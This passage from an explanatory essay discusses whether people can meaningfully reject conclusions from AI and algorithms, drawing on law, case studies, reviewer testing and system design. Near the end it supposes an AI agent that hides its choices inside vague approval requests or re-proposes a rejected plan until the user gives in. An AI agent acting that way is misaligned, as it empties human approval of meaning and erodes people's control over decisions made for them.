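AB 2575 would have abolished this defence. The vendor could still have argued that the surgeon was partly to blame and pointed to any clear warnings it had given about the system's limits. So if a jury thought the surgeon 60% responsible and the vendor 40%, the surgeon's fault could have reduced the vendor's share of liability but not eliminated it. The union National Nurses United (2026) supported the bill partly because it would stop companies from scapegoating the health worker who had used the tool.

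Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that Newsom's veto message doesn't discuss this part, so his reasons for rejecting it are unknown. California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A surgeon therefore can't use that defense, but the veto still lets a vendor try to escape liability by blaming the surgeon.

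The vendor might not succeed, because courts are generally reluctant to treat a foreseeable mistake as a superseding cause. Experiments have repeatedly found that doctors follow some of the wrong advice they receive, so the vendor would struggle to argue that a busy surgeon's reliance on its system was unforeseeable.

### Could protection shield bad judgement?

The best argument for protecting professionals is that patients gain nothing from a surgeon's power to overrule the AI if she is afraid to use it. If her hospital punishes her for overruling it but not for following it, she has a reason to accept findings she thinks are wrong.

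But a badly designed protection could give professionals an incentive to overrule the AI. The Right to Override Act protects a surgeon's job when she overrides the AI, but not when she follows it. If the hospital could discipline her for following a wrong finding but not for overruling a right one, overruling would be safer for her whenever she was in doubt. If the system was right 98% of the time, that would probably harm patients. AB 2575 was better on this point because it protected overriding the AI and relying on it equally.

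The Right to Override Act also makes it hard for a hospital to deal with a surgeon who overrules the AI badly. She may override it whenever that is appropriate "in the judgment of" the professional, and the bill doesn't require that judgment to be reasonable. Suppose she overrules 20 findings and is wrong about 14. The hospital could say it was restricting her work because of the errors and not the overrides, but each error was also an override, so a court would have to decide which was the reason. AB 2575 was clearer on this point because it preserved her duty to meet the standard of care.

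The ban on sharing override data would prevent managers, vendors and insurers from judging professionals by override counts alone. The surgeon was right in 8 of her 13 overrides. If a colleague overruled only two findings and was wrong both times, a manager who saw only the counts would conclude that the surgeon was the problem.

The same ban could prevent a hospital from learning which of its surgeons overrule the system well. Past results helped to show this for bail judges. The bill lets hospitals review the AI's performance, and anonymous data would usually be enough to show that the system keeps mistaking old scars for tumours. But in a department with three surgeons, even anonymous figures might reveal who had overruled it.

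A narrower rule could let a small panel of clinicians see each surgeon's overrides together with her patients' later outcomes, but bar managers from seeing override counts alone. The panel would still need to wait before judging her, since it may take several years of unchanged scans to show that she was right to leave a scar alone.

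## What must organisations and designers do to make rejection possible?

Even when the law forbids a hospital to punish a surgeon for overruling its AI system, she still needs time to look at the scan. Whether she can use her power to overrule depends mostly on the people who buy the system, build it and plan her working day. Many organisations treat the power alone as a safeguard, which may leave patients worse protected than if nobody had claimed to be checking.

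### Oversight as an excuse

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen require officials to keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means that the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and doesn't rely on it too much.

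Green first objects that people can't do this job reliably. Much of his evidence resembles the experiments with wrong advice, but he also gives a reason to expect such results. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. An algorithm can also change what officials think they are deciding. In simulated bail and sentencing cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. A judge might therefore overrule the score often and still neglect the considerations it leaves out.

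His second objection is that agencies use the promise of human oversight to justify algorithms they wouldn't use without it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because the score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court needed to decide whether it was good enough. He concludes that if an algorithm is safe only when officials overrule it often, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

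That seems right for an algorithm that makes many mistakes every day, but less convincing for rare faults. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County compensated for wrong scores before anyone knew the tool was misreading records, and the county could hardly have repaired a fault it hadn't found. Green mentions that study, but sets it against evidence that an algorithm's errors make experts' judgements worse.

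He would keep human checks, but he wants agencies to show that the checks work. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in a written report, with evidence that staff could oversee the algorithm, and the public would have to review and approve the report. This process suits a welfare office better than Marta's lender, which has no voters to answer to, but a regulator could demand the same evidence from a lender.

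### Blaming the nearest person

Officials who can't properly check an algorithm may still have to answer for its mistakes. Susienka worries that they become "moral crumple zones". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from cars, where the crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

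One of her examples is the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

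The operators made the accident worse, as Elish accepts, but they acted on wrong information. The plant's managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor, although a pipe had been causing trouble for weeks. The case also suggests that the power to overrule is not enough, because the operators used it to overrule an automatic system that was right.

Green describes a recent case in Detroit, where police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match. Representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated more thoroughly, but the chief's department had chosen to give detectives the system.

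It is fairer to blame people for what they could control. If a hospital gave Diane's surgeon the ten-year-old scan, twenty minutes to study it and the freedom to decide, it could reasonably ask the surgeon why she had missed the scar. If it gave her none of these, the managers who arranged her work should answer for the mistake first.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, reports that Poland used a computer-based tool from 2014 to 2019 to measure how employable people were and decide what help they could get. Some of the data came from an interview. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that the interview questions sounded open but allowed only fixed answers. For example, a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. An algorithm then placed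 each unemployed person in one of three profiles, with 2% in the first, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

The profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the tool classed about a third of unemployed people as lacking "employment potential", and that they lost access to most programmes and could not appeal.

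The power to overrule an algorithm's result is worth more if it comes with a way to record facts that the system can't take in. Suppose a woman named Halina has a bad back and also looks after her mother, but the form has room for only one main obstacle, so the algorithm can't take both into account. The clerk may hear the whole story and think the resulting profile is wrong. But if the clerk had to defend a different profile, the official record would support the algorithm, because the record would contain only what fit on the form.

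The official purpose of the tool also discouraged exceptions. According to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the tool's supporters presented it as a way to standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational" and "efficient". These are respectable aims, since an applicant's prospects shouldn't depend on which clerk she sees. But managers who adopt a tool to make their staff decide alike may see any disagreement with it as the problem they were trying to solve. Green finds the same conflict throughout oversight policies, which call for officials both to follow consistent rules and to use their discretion.

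Halina had even less chance of challenging her profile than the clerk did. HIIG says people applying for help didn't know how the profiling worked or what its results were, so she might not have known there was a conclusion to dispute.

### What a usable right requires

A person can use the right to reject an AI's conclusion only if six conditions hold. Each person in the earlier examples lacked at least one.

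| Condition | Someone who lacked it | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Marta, who didn't know what her score was based on | The main factors in the score, and how much each one changed it |
| Time | Paul, who spent a minute on each application | Fewer files or more reviewers |
| Competence | Joan, who can't read a scan without the system's marks | Regular practice without the system |
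| Authority | Tess, whose surgeon would have operated even if she had refused | A rule that her refusal stops the operation |
| An alternative | Nadia, if no radiologist at her hospital reads scans unaided | One who does so on some days, or an agreement with another hospital |
| Freedom from reprisal | Paul, whose manager gave him a poor appraisal | Appraisals that don't count how often he disagrees |

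The surgeon and Diane need these conditions met in different forms, since only the surgeon has to be able to read a scan. Somebody must also have a duty to meet each condition. In Paul's case, that means a named manager who is responsible for how many files he gets.

Meeting one condition fully rarely makes up for failing to meet another. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, discuss NarxCare, an American system that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Its prediction is based on all the medicines the patient has bought, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor may know what those painkillers were for, understand the system's mistake and have full authority to write the prescription. But the system labels doctors who prescribe more than it advises as overprescribers, and they risk losing their licences or being prosecuted, so many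 would hesitate to prescribe. A law that only stopped employers from retaliating wouldn't remove this threat, which comes from licensing boards and prosecutors.

### How many files can one person review?

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Suppose the lender wants Paul to review applications properly and cuts his load to 120 files a day. His working day has 480 minutes, so he has four minutes for each file. If he needs twelve minutes to read the accounts, compare them with the score and write down his reasons, 120 files take 1,440 minutes. The lender would need three reviewers if they spent the whole day on files, or four if lunch and email left each of them 400 minutes.

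The lender may decide that this costs too much. It could instead have Paul read 40 files properly and let the system decide the other 80, but it should tell those 80 applicants that no person reviewed their cases. Under European law, it would also have to treat those decisions as fully automated. Having Paul review all 120 files would seem better, but each review could be too short to find anything.

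The lender also has to choose which 40 files Paul reads. These can include applications just below the cut-off, where a small correction would reverse the result. But some should be picked at random from the rest, because an AI system can be badly wrong about a case that it scores with great confidence. Marta scored 41 when she needed 50, so a rule that picked only scores above 45 would have missed her.

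### Does the review catch mistakes?

We can't tell from Paul's override rate whether his reviews work. Suppose he overrules 2 of every 100 refusals. If only 2 of those 100 were wrong, he may have caught every mistake, but if 20 were wrong, he missed at least 18. Green notes that, under some official guidance, decisions may count as solely automated when reviewers agree with a system too often. But a target for disagreement would be a poor remedy, because Paul could meet it by overruling refusals at random.

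The lender would learn more by planting errors. It could take 50 old applications that plainly deserved a loan, attach a false recommendation to refuse to each, and mix them in with Paul's ordinary work. If he catches 20, his catch rate is 40%. Because 50 is a small number, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 54%. The lender can conclude that Paul misses many errors of this kind, but it can't tell whether he is worse at catching them than a colleague who caught 25. It would need about 370 planted errors to estimate his catch rate to within five percentage points.

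The test also has to include refusals the lender knows are correct, because a reviewer who overruled everything would catch all 50 errors. The break-even formula depends on both how often reviewers overrule wrong refusals and how often they overrule correct ones.

Planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. People find it hard to stay alert when a system seldom fails, so Paul would probably do better on a batch full of errors than in his normal work. If one file in 50 contains a planted error, the lender needs 2,500 files to plant 50 errors. At 40 files a day, Paul would take about three months to review them.

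The lender should tell its reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when. Punishing Paul for one bad result would be unwise, because much of it could be luck and the fault may not be his. If his catch rate is low, the lender should first check whether he had the accounts, the twelve minutes and the training. If he had all of these and still missed most of the errors, the lender shouldn't tell Marta that his review protects her. Such a test would supply some of the evidence that Green wants from agencies before they rely on human oversight.

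### Designing for skill

Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, argues that threats to autonomy often come from shortcomings in design rather than from AI itself. Green doubts that training and better design could fully fix the weaknesses of human oversight. They are partly discussing different things, since a designer can make the system show when a case is beyond its abilities, but only the lender can give Paul eight more minutes.

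Buijsman and colleagues consider both the system and the work around it, focusing on people's autonomy within a field of skill. A surgeon, for example, might lose some autonomy in reading scans without losing any in the rest of her life. They divide this kind of autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgements in the field, and authenticity, having values in the field that are really one's own. In their view, not every loss matters, since calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic and this is rarely a problem.

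Using a tool competently includes knowing when to stop and think. A gardener can see that a shovel is cracked, and a radiologist notices when a patient breathes during an MRI scan and pauses it. An AI system usually gives no comparable sign of failure, so its user has only general claims about its accuracy to rely on. Explanations haven't yet solved this problem, as the experiments described earlier also suggest.

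Buijsman and colleagues therefore recommend adding warnings, which they call "defeaters". Some would give the user a reason to doubt the system. The surgeon's screen could show, for instance, that a scan differs greatly from the images used to train the system. Others would point to a different conclusion. NarxCare, for example, could mark prescriptions that came from a vet. The researchers expect such warnings to help, but acknowledge that the evidence is still missing. Much would depend on how often the warnings appeared, because a surgeon who saw one on every third scan would soon stop reading them.

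They also suggest giving the person and the system separate work instead of making the person correct the system. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, by contrast, one radiologist and one AI system, instead of the usual two radiologists, read each mammogram independently. Women had further tests if either reading raised suspicion. Screening became more sensitive and much more efficient.

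This arrangement protects the radiologist's skill and gives the patient a real second judgement. But as Buijsman and colleagues describe it, the radiologist cannot reject the AI system's finding. If only the system flags a mammogram, the woman is still referred. That is acceptable because further tests check both readings, and the woman can decline the tests. It would be much harder to accept if either reading could lead straight to surgery.

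When a person and an AI system have to share one task, Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without the system, much as pilots keep up their training. This might restore Joan's ability to read scans, but it may not teach her to recognise the system's failures. Buijsman and colleagues know of no evidence on whether it does.

### Designing for authenticity

A skilled surgeon may still take on values from the system without noticing. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people used an AI writing assistant to write about whether social media was good for society. The assistant was biased for or against social media. People tended to argue for its side, and the opinions they reported afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

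The experiment shows how a power to reject could gradually lose its value, though it didn't test professionals over several years. Suppose the hospital's system tends to recommend surgery where a cautious doctor would wait. At first, the surgeon overrules many of these recommendations. Two years later she overrules few, because her threshold for acceptable risk has moved towards the system's. If she knows this and approves, she may simply have learned something. Buijsman and colleagues require only that she be able to notice the change, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits the kind of doctor she wants to be.

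One of their proposals is "positive friction", which means slowing people down when they ought to reflect. The surgeon might have to write down what matters most to Diane before she sees a recommendation. Friction has to apply to accepting as well as rejecting. If a surgeon must explain herself only when she disagrees, agreeing becomes easier, whether or not she has reflected. Allegheny County created this imbalance by requiring workers to get a supervisor's approval to drop a flagged call, but not to investigate it.

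Another proposal is for systems to adapt to their users' values. This could protect people whose values differ from the mainly Western ones in many current systems. But adapting this way would be risky for Mona, whose health app had made her want every risk removed. The system would treat this fear of risk as her own value and give her more advice to match. Before a system adapts to what someone now wants, it should at least show them what it has inferred and how their choices have changed.

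### Questions for developers

Before the surgeon sees a conclusion, developers have made many of the choices that determine what she can reject. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) divides the development of a machine-learning system into four stages and proposes 14 questions for its developers. The table applies one question from each stage to the Polish tool.

| Stage | Question | The Polish tool |
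|---|---|---|
| The world: deciding what the system is for | Does it make default decisions for the user, and what effect will they have? | It determined which help a person could apply for |
| Knowledge representation: turning reality into data | Are the possible outcomes rich enough for the user to define the relevant decisions? | It had three profiles, so an unusual case had to fit one of them |
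| The model: learning from the data | Can it explain its results in a way that lets the user react? | An explanation would have had little use without an appeal |
| Prediction: using the system | Do its inputs depend on earlier models, and how do the developers handle feedback loops? | People who lost access to programmes might stay unemployed, and so look less employable the next time |

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also think that a system should be able to withhold a result when it is very uncertain. Developers often make systems produce an answer even then. If the hospital's system gave no finding for the scans where it was most uncertain, the surgeon would have to read them without a suggestion, and she would know that they needed her closest attention.

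These questions are useful mainly because developers answer them early. It is much easier to add "wait three months" to a list of options before the hospital buys the system than after its surgeons have used it for a year. But the questions have no pass mark, and the developers who answer them are judging their own work. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also concentrate on the end-user, and at Marta's lender that is Paul. Marta never uses the system, so someone should ask each question again on her behalf.

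### When approval becomes a formality

AI agents create a new form of the problem because they can do most of a task and then ask a person to approve it. For *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed software developers at Microsoft about where they did and didn't want AI in their work. They sorted 1,535 responses from 448 developers by the most independence each would allow AI.

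In 74% of the responses, developers would let the AI do no more than produce work that took effect after they approved it. In another 10%, they would let it go ahead unless they stopped it, and in 16% they would let it work with almost no human involvement. Developers kept the most control over design and planning and over human work such as mentoring, where they typically let AI only make suggestions.

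Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work at all. Those who identified strongly with a task were less likely to give up their final approval. But when a task was one standard deviation more demanding, the odds that a developer would let AI decide without required approval were about 20% higher. One developer explained that there was "simply too much work to do".

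The study reports stated preferences from one company that strongly favours AI, and it shows only correlations. The result about demands should still worry managers. A team may stop checking an agent's work because it has good evidence that the agent is reliable, as Kavita had about her hospital's system, or just because the team is overworked.

Choudhuri and colleagues warn about the "hollow orchestrator", a developer who keeps her job title but can no longer follow the work she has to approve, so she can reject it in name only. They recommend holding developers accountable for how they reviewed the work as well as for how it turned out. This would give developers a reason to read the code before approving it, instead of just preparing an explanation after it fails.

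The same thing can happen to the surgeon whose agent prepares her referrals and bookings. If it asks for her approval 90 times a day and each request takes two minutes to review properly, she needs three hours a day for approvals. She will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. If the agent instead asks once, "Proceed with the plan?", she may approve nine choices without knowing the agent made them.

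A better arrangement separates steps that people can easily undo from steps that nobody can. The agent could draft Diane's referral without asking her, since she can delete the draft. It would have to ask before sending her records to another hospital, because she can't make the staff there forget what they have read. The request should state what the agent plans to do and the main alternative.

The surgeon's rejection also has to stand. If the agent keeps proposing the same plan in different words, she may eventually agree because she is tired. It should raise the plan again only if something relevant has changed, such as a new test result, and it should tell her what changed.

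The hospital can test these approvals much as the lender tests Paul's reviews. In occasional simulated cases, the agent could propose a plan with a known mistake, such as a biopsy of the wrong lung. If surgeons approve most of these plans, the hospital shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.
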